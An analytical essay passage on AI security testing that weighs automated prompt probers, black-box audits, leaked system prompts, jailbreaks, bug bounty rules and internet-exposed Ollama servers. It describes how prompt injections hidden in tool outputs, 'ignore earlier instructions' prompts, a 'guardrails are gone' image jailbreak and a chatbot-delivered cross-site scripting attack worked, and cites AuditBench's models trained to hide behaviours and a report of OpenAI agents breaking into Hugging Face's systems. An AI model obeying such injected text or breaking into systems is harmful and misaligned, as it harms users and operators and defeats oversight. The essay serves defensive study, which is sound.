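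This case is also slightly awkward because the weak point was a preview window, so the attacker didn't need to make the model use a powerful tool. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, concluded that security controls for AI are only as strong as the application around them, which is close to what Wiz concluded from DeepSeek's open database. Both companies blame ordinary software near the model, but they differ over how an outsider would notice the problem.

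### Tools that plant the content themselves

The claim that automated tools supply nothing but a prompt is becoming outdated. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, garak now has more than 190 probes, some for prompt injection and some for agents. It can test a full application, including the tools and safeguards around the model.

Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* describes a service that builds on PyRIT. The service gives an agent a harmless user request and hides the attack in what one of the agent's tools returns, such as an email or a document. It then checks whether the agent does something unsafe. It examines the output of tools as well as the agent's replies, which addresses part of the Cloud Security Alliance's complaint.

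Microsoft described many limits of the service in late 2025. All the sensitive data was synthetic, and the mock tools could only return data, so they couldn't imitate a tool that changes something. The agent had to run on Microsoft's Foundry platform. The service did not support agents that operate a browser or call functions their developers had written, which left out many of the agents that people worry about. The tests for leaks of sensitive data consisted of a single English message and ignored anything stored in the agent's memory.

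Microsoft can remove limits like these over time, but the service would still depend on the agent's owner running it and letting it decide what the tools return. The landlord in the RentDesk example could feed the assistant a fake invoice with a hidden instruction and then check the ledger. A stranger who emailed the same invoice could not check it. So the critics are right about what a stranger's probe can find, but they underestimate what the same software can find when the owner uses it. An owner who reads only the assistant's reply, without checking records such as the ledger, loses most of that advantage.

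### The academic case against black-box access

Researchers who study AI audits make a similar argument, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues first stated in full in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, AI companies that invited outside auditors mostly let them send queries to a model and read its outputs. Casper and colleagues thought this was far too little access, and compared it to judging software without being able to read or change its source code.

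The most general reason for this view is that a model accepts a practically endless variety of inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and they miss unusual failures. Testing can prove that a problem exists, but it can't rule out problems it hasn't found. Auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. When the health insurer's assistant that El Yadini describes refuses a request, an outsider can't easily tell whether the refusal came from the model or the safety classifier, which matters to anyone looking for a way past one of them. And a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

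Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including source code, documentation and internal test results.

Their subject is the auditing of models for problems such as bias, deception and dangerous abilities, so critics of scanning need some care in borrowing their argument. Reading the preview's code would have helped someone find the popup flaw in ChatGPT, but seeing the model's internal calculations would not. The case for outside-the-box access applies to AI products much better than the case for opening up the model.

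Later work has mostly treated black-box testing as a starting point. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it "minimally necessary" for an informative audit and says it suits AI systems well, because an auditor can query them repeatedly and see how they would behave in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats it as the minimum and reserves deeper access, of which companies still give outsiders very little, for high-stakes questions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that growing secrecy at AI companies makes black-box methods more desirable, and that outsiders often notice behaviour that doesn't come up in a company's controlled tests.

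Experiments don't show a simple advantage for deeper access either. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, then had an AI agent investigate each model. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% using the best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue. Three black-box tools outperformed every tool that looked inside the model.

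This result counts against the view that looking inside a model is always better, but it is weaker support for probing products than it seems. The improvement largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit. The term "black-box" was also used loosely, since the agent could write the target's system prompt and the best tool bypassed the chat format altogether. Visitors to a company's chatbot usually can't do either.

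Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the trade-off directly. They varied how much of a model an automated auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor itself was. The results depended on the task:

- For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than extra access.
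- For catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another, access was decisive.
- For detecting lies by a language model, seeing one internal layer made the crucial difference, and access to more layers mattered much less.

Goyal and colleagues also give an example of how incomplete inside access can be. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They could not query the main model involved, although even the most basic black-box audit allows that.

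### Why "not enough" is different from "little value"

The critics have shown that a clean scan doesn't prove an agent is safe. This doesn't mean that scanning has little value, although some people draw that conclusion.

An owner learns much more from a hit than from a clean result. The critics' best points are all about flaws that a tool misses. When Wiz's query returned a list of tables from DeepSeek's database, the database was open, however many other flaws the researchers had missed. Casper and colleagues themselves accept this asymmetry when they say that black-box tests can show that failures exist.

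A method that misses the worst flaws is still worth using if it takes little effort and sometimes finds bad ones. Wiz needed only minutes to find DeepSeek's database. The Cloud Security Alliance makes a similar case for prompt probers. It calls PyRIT a "force multiplier" and recommends it as a starting point, because most organisations are at an early stage of testing their agents and need something they can run repeatedly.

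A critic could reply that a clean report does harm by reassuring people, because a company that gets one may cancel the expensive human test that would have found the real problem. This seems quite plausible for some companies, but none of the critics here has data on how managers respond to clean reports. The obvious remedy would be for reports to state what the tool tried and what it couldn't have detected, much the same transparency that Casper and colleagues ask of auditors.

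### The two sides mean different tools

Critics of automated testing usually mean tools that send prompts to models. The Cloud Security Alliance examined PyRIT, garak's developers wrote about their own tool, and the academic literature is about querying models. Defenders of outside probing usually cite checks for exposed data, such as Wiz's port scans and UpGuard's reading of databases that had no access rules.

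Both sides can be right because the tools look for different things. Much of the disagreement would probably disappear if people named the tool they meant.

Five real disagreements would remain:

- **What counts as a flaw.** Prompt probers mostly report leaked system prompts and jailbreaks. If these are security flaws, the tools find a great many, and if they aren't, much of what the tools report is beside the point.
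- **Whose flaw an open server is.** A company that runs a model server without a login has made a mistake, but it is debatable whether the maker of the server software has made one too.
- **What can be automated.** Some flaws that people found by hand would have been easy for a program. Others took a person's judgement at a step that no existing tool performs.
- **What share of the record is reachable.** Striking cases like DeepSeek's database and the Lockdown Mode bypass can't settle how many published flaws a request from outside could have revealed.
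- **What attackers use.** Critics judge flaws largely by the damage they could do. If criminals mostly break in through open servers and known bugs, a scanner that finds only those is worth more than the critics allow.

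## Whether leaked system prompts and jailbroken chatbots are security flaws

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft pay outsiders to report security flaws, but they mostly refuse to pay for leaked system prompts and jailbreaks, which are the easiest things to find by probing a chatbot with prompts. They have good reasons to refuse payment for leaked prompts, but weaker ones for jailbreaks.

### Why a model can repeat its instructions

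As jinnu92 notes in *LLM07 System Prompt Leakage*, the system prompt and the user's message sit in the same context window, which is all the text the model works from when it writes a reply. The model has to read the system prompt to follow it. Models are also very good at copying earlier text, since people constantly ask them to quote, summarise and translate.

Developers train their models to give the system prompt priority over what users type. This makes a refusal likely, but the model has no separate, protected place for the prompt. An operator's instruction to keep the prompt secret is another sentence in the same text, and it may not outweigh the user's request. A blunt request often fails, but a request for a translation, or for raw data of the kind that Quarkslab's testers demanded from the health insurer's assistant, may succeed because it looks less like the requests the model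 learned to refuse.

### Telling a real leak from an invented one

Instead of revealing its system prompt, a model may make up a convincing fake. An earlier version of Microsoft's bounty rules for its Copilot assistant listed "supposedly" leaked prompts under hallucination, along with cases where the model only appears to run a program.

The simplest way to check whether a leaked prompt is real is to ask for it again in a fresh session with no memory of earlier chats. A real prompt should come back in the same words each time, apart from details such as the date or the user's name, while an invented one usually changes.

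A careful tester repeats the question and also varies it, for example by asking for the text in French or for the sentence after a particular phrase. Repetition alone isn't quite enough because a model can make up the same text twice, especially a stock line like "You are a helpful assistant". If the replies all match the same long, unusual passage, the model is almost certainly copying it. A tool can do the same test by comparing replies from separate sessions and, unlike garak's check, doesn't need the original text.

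Comparing the leaked text with the original prompt is more reliable, but only some people have the original. The owner does, and can also plant a random string in the prompt that no model would guess, then check whether it appears in the output. An outsider has the original only if the developer has published it.

Some testers instead check whether the chatbot follows the rules in the leaked text. This is weaker evidence, because a chatbot that never discusses politics might generate a made-up rule against discussing politics, and its behaviour would still match the rule.

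### From Bing Chat to Open WebUI

Microsoft opened its Bing Chat assistant to testers in February 2023. Within days, Stanford student Kevin Liu told it to ignore its earlier instructions and asked what was written at the start of the text above his message. Bing Chat replied with a long list of rules, including its internal name, Sydney. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got much the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer. Microsoft then confirmed that the rules were real. LLM Armor's *LLM07* points out that the leaked text included the instruction to keep the prompt secret.

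The leak embarrassed Microsoft and entertained a good many people. It didn't give anybody access to another user's chats or to Microsoft's systems.

A leak in February 2025 did more damage, though only to the developer's reputation. Users who asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the line and blamed an employee who had added it without asking, and xAI removed it. The public was surely better off knowing about the line, which makes the leak an unusual security incident. In May, after another unapproved change had made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated chats, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts.

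System prompts can now leak through audio as well as text. In November 2025 the British security company Mindgard recovered instructions from OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 by generating short clips in which a voice read them aloud, then transcribing the audio.

Some system prompts leak without any conversation with a chatbot. Open WebUI is a program that gives an organisation's staff a chat page for the models it chooses. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how the page requested a list of models whenever somebody logged in. The reply included the system prompts that an administrator had written, and ordinary users could read them. The entry rates the severity at 6.5 out of 10. Ordinary code sent data to people who had no permission to see it, which is an access-control flaw even if a chatbot revealing its prompt in conversation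 is not considered a security flaw. The harm depended on what the administrators had written in their prompts.

The clearest harm comes from prompts that contain working credentials. jinnu92 writes that researchers have found API keys and database connection strings in prompts they extracted from commercial products. Anyone who reads such a key can use it until the owner cancels it. Leaks can also hurt people who sell access to a chatbot built on a clever prompt, because they have little left to sell once the prompt appears in a public collection of extracted prompts.

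### What OWASP advises, and developers who publish their prompts

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, keeps a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The seventh entry in the 2025 edition is *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. In it, OWASP explains that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that revealing it is not the real risk. The entry does use the word "vulnerability", though, and people often cite it as proof that a leaked prompt is one.

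According to OWASP, the real risk arises when an operator puts something sensitive in the prompt, such as a password, or relies on the model to enforce rules that ordinary code should enforce, such as which users may change a record. OWASP therefore advises operators to keep credentials, roles and permissions out of the prompt, and to check permissions in software that gives the same answer every time. It also recommends using a separate program to inspect the model's output. Keeping the prompt's exact wording secret wouldn't achieve much, because attackers can work out most of a chatbot's rules by using it and seeing what it refuses.

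One of OWASP's own examples is less convincing. In it, a hypothetical bank's chatbot has a prompt that mentions a limit of $5,000 a day on transactions, and OWASP suggests that knowing this lets attackers get around the limit. That is true only if the chatbot enforces the limit. If the bank's payment software checks every transfer, a customer who knows the figure still can't exceed it. If the chatbot does enforce the limit, the bank is vulnerable even if the prompt never leaks, since a customer might talk the chatbot into a larger transfer without knowing the limit.

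Some developers act on this reasoning. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that techniques for extracting its Claude models' system prompts "are not cybersecurity risks" and that it doesn't intend to prevent them, since it publishes the prompts anyway. The published prompts haven't always been complete. In May 2025 Simon Willison found that a leaked version of the Claude 4 prompt included tool instructions that Anthropic had left out of the published one. He learned something useful about the product from the leak but gained no control over it.

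Anthropic's example shows that a system prompt can be harmless to reveal, but not that every prompt is. Anthropic writes its prompts knowing that strangers will read them, whereas a hospital's contractor may have written one in a hurry and included a database password.

F5's *Module 7*, a training exercise from a network security vendor, takes the opposite view and compares leaking a prompt to disclosing a product's sensitive source code. The comparison is good, but it supports the other side at least as much. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their source code private, but a great deal of secure software is open source. Engineers expect a program to stay secure even when an attacker can read it, so a product that becomes unsafe once somebody reads its prompt had a flaw before the leak.

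Owners can also check a system prompt much more easily by reading it than by extracting it through the chatbot. They will spot a password or an access rule in a few minutes, with no risk that the model invents anything. An owner therefore learns rather little from a prober's report of "system prompt leaked", but an outsider learns more, because the outsider has no other way to find out whether the prompt contains a password.

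### Three chatbots that said the wrong thing

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a chatbot on its website that used an OpenAI model. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told it to agree with everything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Tahoe SUV for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. The dealership took the chatbot down after screenshots spread quickly, and it did not sell Bakke the car.

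A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the British delivery company DPD, was looking for a missing parcel. DPD's chatbot couldn't help him or connect him to a person, so he amused himself by getting it to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat. The incident embarrassed DPD and left it temporarily without the chatbot, but did it no other harm.

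Both chatbots were harmless because they could only produce text. If the dealership had connected its chatbot to a tool that issued sales contracts, Bakke's message might have gotten him a very cheap car. Someone probing it with prompts would see the same reply whether or not it had that tool.

Air Canada's chatbot did cost the company money, though nobody attacked it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia.

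In February 2024 the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

Moffatt asked a chatbot an honest question and won his money because he had reasonably relied on the answer. Bakke made a chatbot call its offer of a car legally binding but didn't get the car. He could hardly have claimed to rely on an offer that he had dictated himself.

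A tool that looks for jailbreaks would have missed the Air Canada chatbot's mistake, because the question was polite and the answer broke no content rule. Catching it would have required sending the chatbot ordinary questions about fares and comparing its answers with the airline's policy. Air Canada could easily have arranged this test, but nobody markets it as an attack.

### Lenovo's chatbot and an old web flaw

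In August 2025 Cybernews described a more serious problem in Lena, the support chatbot of the computer maker Lenovo. In one message of about 400 characters, Cybernews researchers asked Lena for product information formatted as web-page code. They also asked it to include an element that would send the reader's session cookies, the data that keeps somebody logged in, to a server they controlled. Lena included the element in its answer, and the chat page ran the code when it should have displayed it as text.

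The page also saved the conversation, so when the researchers asked to speak to a person, the code ran again in the support agent's browser. An attacker with the agent's cookies could have entered Lenovo's support system as that agent. Lenovo fixed the problem before Cybernews published.

This is cross-site scripting, a flaw that web developers have known about for decades. The attack needed Lena to comply, so a model that refused would have stopped this message. But another wording might have worked, so the more important repair was to make the page treat all model output as untrusted text. OWASP has a separate entry for this flaw, improper output handling.

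Lena writing the code would have mattered little on its own, since anyone can write such code or copy it from a textbook. It became a security flaw because another part of the product ran the code in someone else's browser.

### Mindgard and ChatGPT's image rules

In June 2026 Mindgard found that ChatGPT would produce violent and sexually explicit images that OpenAI's rules forbid. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that the researchers only slightly changed a widely used prompt that was originally written as a joke. According to Mindgard, they told the model only that its guardrails were gone and that it could generate without restriction, and never asked for such images in the prompt.

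The BBC saw some of the results. Its report, which MyJoyOnline republished, describes a picture of a dead young woman covered in blood. ChatGPT titled it "Grim crime scene aftermath". Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, said the images left him "shaken, and in tears".

OpenAI said it had added safeguards to block such requests. Mindgard tested again and found that a minor variation of the prompt still worked. Mindgard guessed that OpenAI had put a simple classifier in front of the model without changing the model's underlying tendency. Graphic Online, which also carried the BBC's report, printed a redacted image that Mindgard had made after OpenAI's announcement. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the jailbreak also worked on Grok, which produced pictures of nude women or bloody body parts with little or no instruction.

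Mindgard sells this kind of testing, and its explanation of why the fix failed is a guess about a system it can't see into. But the images are hard to dispute, since journalists saw them.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Microsoft's red team, separates security impacts, such as stolen data and passwords, from safety impacts, such as violent or hateful content. Mindgard's finding clearly belongs with the safety impacts, since nobody lost an account or any data. A determined person could make similar pictures with image software that has no filters. The flaw was worst for ordinary users, some of them presumably young, who might try a popular joke prompt and get a picture of a corpse.

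A prompt prober would be useful here too, whether or not the finding counts as a security flaw. After a fix, it can send hundreds of small variations of the original prompt and have an image classifier judge the results. The company would quickly learn whether it had fixed the problem or only blocked the original wording.

### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Its rules are a good guide to what a company counts as a flaw, because the company has to pay, sometimes large sums, for whatever it includes. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for all but the mildest security flaws.

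The rules for accepting reports of leaked system prompts have become stricter. Google (2023) accepted an extracted prompt only if it contained sensitive information. Microsoft (2023) rated the severity of an extracted prompt by how confidential its contents were. Microsoft has since dropped that approach and now says that extracting a system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* and its rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office work, both list such leaks among the reports that typically earn no reward.

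All four companies exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary bounties:

| Company | Leaked system prompts | Jailbreaks | Where else a jailbreak report can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not named, but flaws that expose proprietary information are in scope | Out of scope, with case-by-case exceptions for direct harm to users | Private campaigns, such as those on biological risk |
| Anthropic | Not named in the bounty rules; it does not try to prevent them | Out of scope | An email address, invitation-only bounties, and an open but unpaid programme for hacking-related jailbreaks |
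| Google | In scope under the 2023 rules if the prompt contains sensitive information | Out of scope | Feedback buttons inside its products |
| Microsoft | Not a vulnerability | Unpaid unless they affect the security of someone other than the attacker | A separate route for content problems, without severity ratings |

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs", according to TechTarget. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google's view that a bounty isn't the right format for problems with content.

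Mindgard's second test supports this. OpenAI blocked one wording, but a slightly different one worked. A company that paid for every successful wording would soon be paying for one slight variation after another.

Companies can make their products harder to jailbreak, and they can evidently do this well or badly, as with any other part of security. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents tests by FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no jailbreak of this kind below about $14,000. The cost of breaking a product's safeguards is well worth measuring, though there is little value in paying for a single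 jailbreak prompt.

The other reasons concern harm. Google's 2023 rules excluded jailbreaks that produce forbidden content "in your own session", where only the person who asked for it sees it. OpenAI (2026) excludes those that make a model use rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine. Both exclusions are sensible, and both would cover the Chevrolet and DPD cases. They don't cover a jailbreak that gets a model to explain something dangerous that the user could not have found elsewhere.

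AI companies sometimes pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited selected researchers to find one prompt that would make the model answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, starting from a clean chat. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a similar invitation-only programme. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that one of Anthropic's programmes, from May 2025, offered up to $25,000 for each new jailbreak but was open for only about a week.

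The companies running these programmes consider some jailbreaks serious enough to pay for. They are looking for universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic defines as ones that consistently get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of topics.

### The case for treating jailbreaks like other flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, think the companies' arrangements are inadequate. Both authors work on AI safety, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI. They point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that chatbots will help them with weapons and attack plans. Someone who discovers such a jailbreak needs somewhere to report it, and ordinary bounty programs don't accept it.

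The special programmes are hard to use. Researchers who join those on chemical and biological weapons have to sign a confidentiality agreement that can stop them from ever publishing their findings or warning another company whose model has the same weakness. The company running the programme also judges how severe each finding is, using rules that outsiders usually can't see.

Rich Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

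Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their severity rules, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their work once a flaw is fixed. They also want an independent organisation to eventually receive reports and pass them to every affected company, as CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has done for software flaws since 1988.

All this makes a strong case for a better way to report *dangerous* jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that every jailbreak is a security flaw, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't really argue that it is. Their examples are mostly of universal jailbreaks and of help with weapons or hacking, which are much more serious than a chatbot writing a rude poem about a parcel company.

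Automated probing from outside can find jailbreaks of this serious kind. CNAS (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes a method that starts with harmful requests hidden in random noise. The method gradually removes the noise while improving the attack text, until the plain requests get through. CNAS also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. So a typical prober's findings look trivial partly because of what people ask it to look for.

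The events around Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026 showed how badly people need a way to tell serious cases from the rest. The US government cut off access to the model within days of its launch, reportedly because of a single narrow jailbreak related to hacking. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that 0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, already had eleven of its own. If the number of jailbreaks were what mattered, the government should have acted sooner or not at all. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's conclusion that the industry has no consistent way to assess a jailbreak.

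### A test for both

Whether a leaked system prompt or a jailbroken chatbot is a security flaw usually depends on what the attacker can do afterwards that was not possible before. Microsoft (2024) wrote that because a jailbreak is a technique, its severity should depend only on its consequences.

Anthropic's draft framework for rating hacking-related jailbreaks makes the question more precise. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that Anthropic modelled it on the scoring system the software industry uses for ordinary flaws. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

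- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the first score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak counts as informational.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, because no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model would behave the same way in both cases, so nobody could tell how severe the jailbreak was from the model's reply alone.

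Applied to the cases above, the question gives these answers:

| Case | What the attacker can newly do | Security flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's leaked rules | Read the rules | No |
| A prompt that contains a working key | Use whatever the key opens | Yes |
| Open WebUI | Read text that an administrator had restricted | Yes, but minor if the prompts hold no secrets |
| Chevrolet and DPD | Post embarrassing screenshots | No |
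| Lenovo | Enter the support system as an agent | Yes |
| ChatGPT's image rules | Make pictures that other software can already make | No, though a safeguard failed |
| A universal jailbreak for weapons or hacking | Get expert help that was not otherwise available | Yes |

The test covers only attackers, so it leaves out the Air Canada case, which had none, and gives too little weight to a teenager seeing a picture of a corpse. A company should fix both failures, even if they belong to a different department. But calling them security flaws would put them on the same list as stolen passwords, where they would get either too much attention or, more likely, none.

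Prompt-probing tools can apply only part of the test. After extracting a system prompt, a tool can search it for internal addresses or strings that look like keys, and the owner can check whether a key still works. For a jailbreak, a tool can establish that the model broke a rule, but it can't easily check whether the answer was correct or whether a search engine would have returned the same information.

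That judgement usually takes an expert in the subject, whether chemistry or hacking, and it has to be made again as other tools improve. Companies leave this work to whoever sends the report. Under its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic may close theoretical or false reports from automated scanners without a reward, and anyone who wants to be paid must confirm the flaw and supply a working demonstration.

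## Whether open model servers found by internet scans are product flaws

Many people who run a language model on their own computer have opened it to the whole internet, often without realising what that means. Exposure scanners are good at finding these servers. Most surveys look for Ollama, the program Cisco's scanner searched for, and their counts range from about 1,100 to about 300,000 servers.

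Scans usually identify open servers correctly, but it is harder to say whose flaw the openness is. Ollama's makers left out a login on purpose, and strangers could usually get in only after somebody had changed a setting.

### What a stranger can do with an open server

Other programs use Ollama through an API, a set of web addresses that accept requests. According to Ollama's documentation, the local API "does not require authentication". By default it listens at 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. The lack of authentication is reasonable on a laptop with this default, since anybody who can send Ollama a request is already using the laptop.

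An owner who wants to reach the model from another device can change the listening address to 0.0.0.0. Ollama then accepts requests on every network the computer is connected to, still without requiring a login. Behind a home router, usually only the other devices in the house can reach it. On a rented cloud server, anyone on the internet may be able to, unless a firewall blocks the port.

A stranger can then do nearly everything the owner can. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) points out that visitors can use the API to list the models, run them at the owner's expense, delete them, fill the disk with new ones, or create a model with a system prompt of their own. When insecurestack tested deletion on a private server, Ollama removed the model without requiring credentials. Oligo's *More Models, More ProbLLMs* describes how a single request also makes Ollama send a stored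 model to an attacker's server. This hardly matters for a free model anybody can download, but it could be a serious loss for a company that trained its own.

Some open servers also pass requests on to paid services. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, counted 518 models that were connections to well-known commercial ones, from companies such as Anthropic and Google. Ollama sells access to models in its cloud, and the local API can use them once the owner has signed in. A stranger on an open server could presumably use them too, on the owner's account.

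Ollama's "tool-calling" label means that a model can generate a request to use a tool, which the program that sent the prompt then has to run. A stranger who prompts an open Ollama server would therefore mostly get back a request to run a tool on their own computer. *Silent Brothers*, a SentinelLABS study carried out with the scanning company Censys, reports that over 48% of open Ollama hosts advertise tool-calling, and makes the common but overstated claim that these hosts can run code and reach other systems.

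The danger is much greater when the tool is on the open server itself. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues from the security company TrendAI, found 70 hosts that offered a tool for running database queries to everybody, not only to AI agents.

An open Ollama server normally doesn't reveal other people's chats, because Ollama doesn't store them. In this respect it is less harmful than an open database like DeepSeek's.

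### What each step of a survey proves

A survey usually starts by searching the server replies stored in an index such as Shodan or Censys. A match shows that something resembling Ollama answered when the index last scanned that address. The server may have gone offline since, or it may be running another program.

The researchers then ask the server for its status or version. The expected reply shows that the server is online and probably runs Ollama. This step can greatly reduce the count. Girnus and colleagues identified nearly 230,000 hosts that had run Ollama at some point in late 2025, but only about 113,000 gave the expected replies.

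Scans can misidentify servers. Cisco reported that many of the Ollama servers it found sent responses naming Uvicorn, a web server for Python programs, and treated this as a further sign of Ollama. But Ollama is written in Go and doesn't use Uvicorn. Those servers were probably running another program in front of Ollama, or one that imitated Ollama.

Requesting a server's list of models shows whether strangers can read it without a login, but not whether any of the models work. A related request lists the models currently in memory, and insecurestack found at least one on 8–12% of the European servers it sampled. By default, Ollama removes a model from memory after five minutes without use, so somebody, perhaps the owner or another stranger, had probably used those servers in the previous few minutes.

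A scan proves that strangers can use a model only if the model answers a test prompt, such as Cisco's simple sum or Marr's "Hello". In Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), about 1,500 of 10,600 servers answered at least one of two questions, one about the model's purpose and one about its prompt. Several hundred of those answered only one, although both were equally easy, and Censys thought timeouts might be the reason. A server's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that it is protected.

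### Why the counts differ so much

The largest differences between counts come from how long the researchers watched. Suppose a scanner sees ten servers a day for 30 days, the same eight each day plus two new ones. The count for any single day is 10, but the 30-day count is 68 because it includes the eight permanent servers and 60 that each appeared once.

The SentinelLABS study shows the same effect on a large scale. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS recorded 175,108 different hosts in 7.23 million observations. That averages about 24,700 observations a day, which would also be the average number of hosts seen daily if each was recorded at most once a day. A core of some 23,000 hosts accounted for 76% of the observations, or about 18,800 a day. The other 152,000 added about 5,900 a day, and more than a third of all the hosts appeared only once.

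Some of those 152,000 hosts may be the same machine counted more than once. Scans generally tell hosts apart by their internet addresses, and many home internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time. A home computer that got a new address every week would count as 42 hosts over the 293 days.

The count also depends on where researchers look. Cisco searched the usual ports through Shodan. That same month, Censys, which checks all 65,535 ports, counted 21,100 hosts in a single day. After Censys removed suspicious hosts, over a quarter of the remaining servers were on unusual ports. That explains only part of the gap between the two counts, and the rest probably comes from Shodan's coverage, which Cisco lists as a limitation.

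Marr used yet another method to choose hosts, searching public certificate records for names beginning with words like "ai" or "llm". This leaves out any server whose name doesn't begin with such a word.

LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) relies on the company's own continuous scan. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports Mysterium VPN's count of "AI endpoints", a broader term than Ollama servers. Only 2% of those endpoints had an HTTP login, but the other 98% were not necessarily open, because many web applications show their own login page instead.

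| Source | When | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligo | 2024 | Addresses running Ollama | About 10,000 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Ollama servers found through Shodan | 1,139, of which 214 answered a prompt |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Ollama hosts on any port | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys; about 1,500 answered a prompt |
| Girnus and colleagues | September to mid-December 2025 | Hosts that ran Ollama at any point | Nearly 230,000, of which 113,000 confirmed |
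| SentinelLABS | 293 days, published early 2026 | Ollama hosts seen at any point | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers without a login | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan's results for Ollama | Over 25,000 |
| Marr | 2026 | Ollama servers with AI-related names | Over 5,200, of which 1,652 answered a prompt |
| *Bleeding Llama* | May 2026 | Ollama servers, method not given | About 300,000 |
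| Paganini | September 2026 | AI endpoints | 36,769 |

These counts don't show a large rise in the number of servers. When insecurestack compared its 25,000 servers with Cisco's 1,139, it concluded that better indexing alone couldn't explain a 22-fold increase. But Censys had already counted 21,100 in the month of Cisco's scan, so the number may have grown by only about a fifth.

Marr got answers from 31% of the servers he prompted, and Cisco from about 19% of all the servers it found. Marr took the difference as a sign that the problem was getting worse, but the two percentages can't be compared. He prompted only servers that listed a model, while most of the servers Cisco found had no model to answer with.

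### Decoys, hobby machines and deliberate sharing

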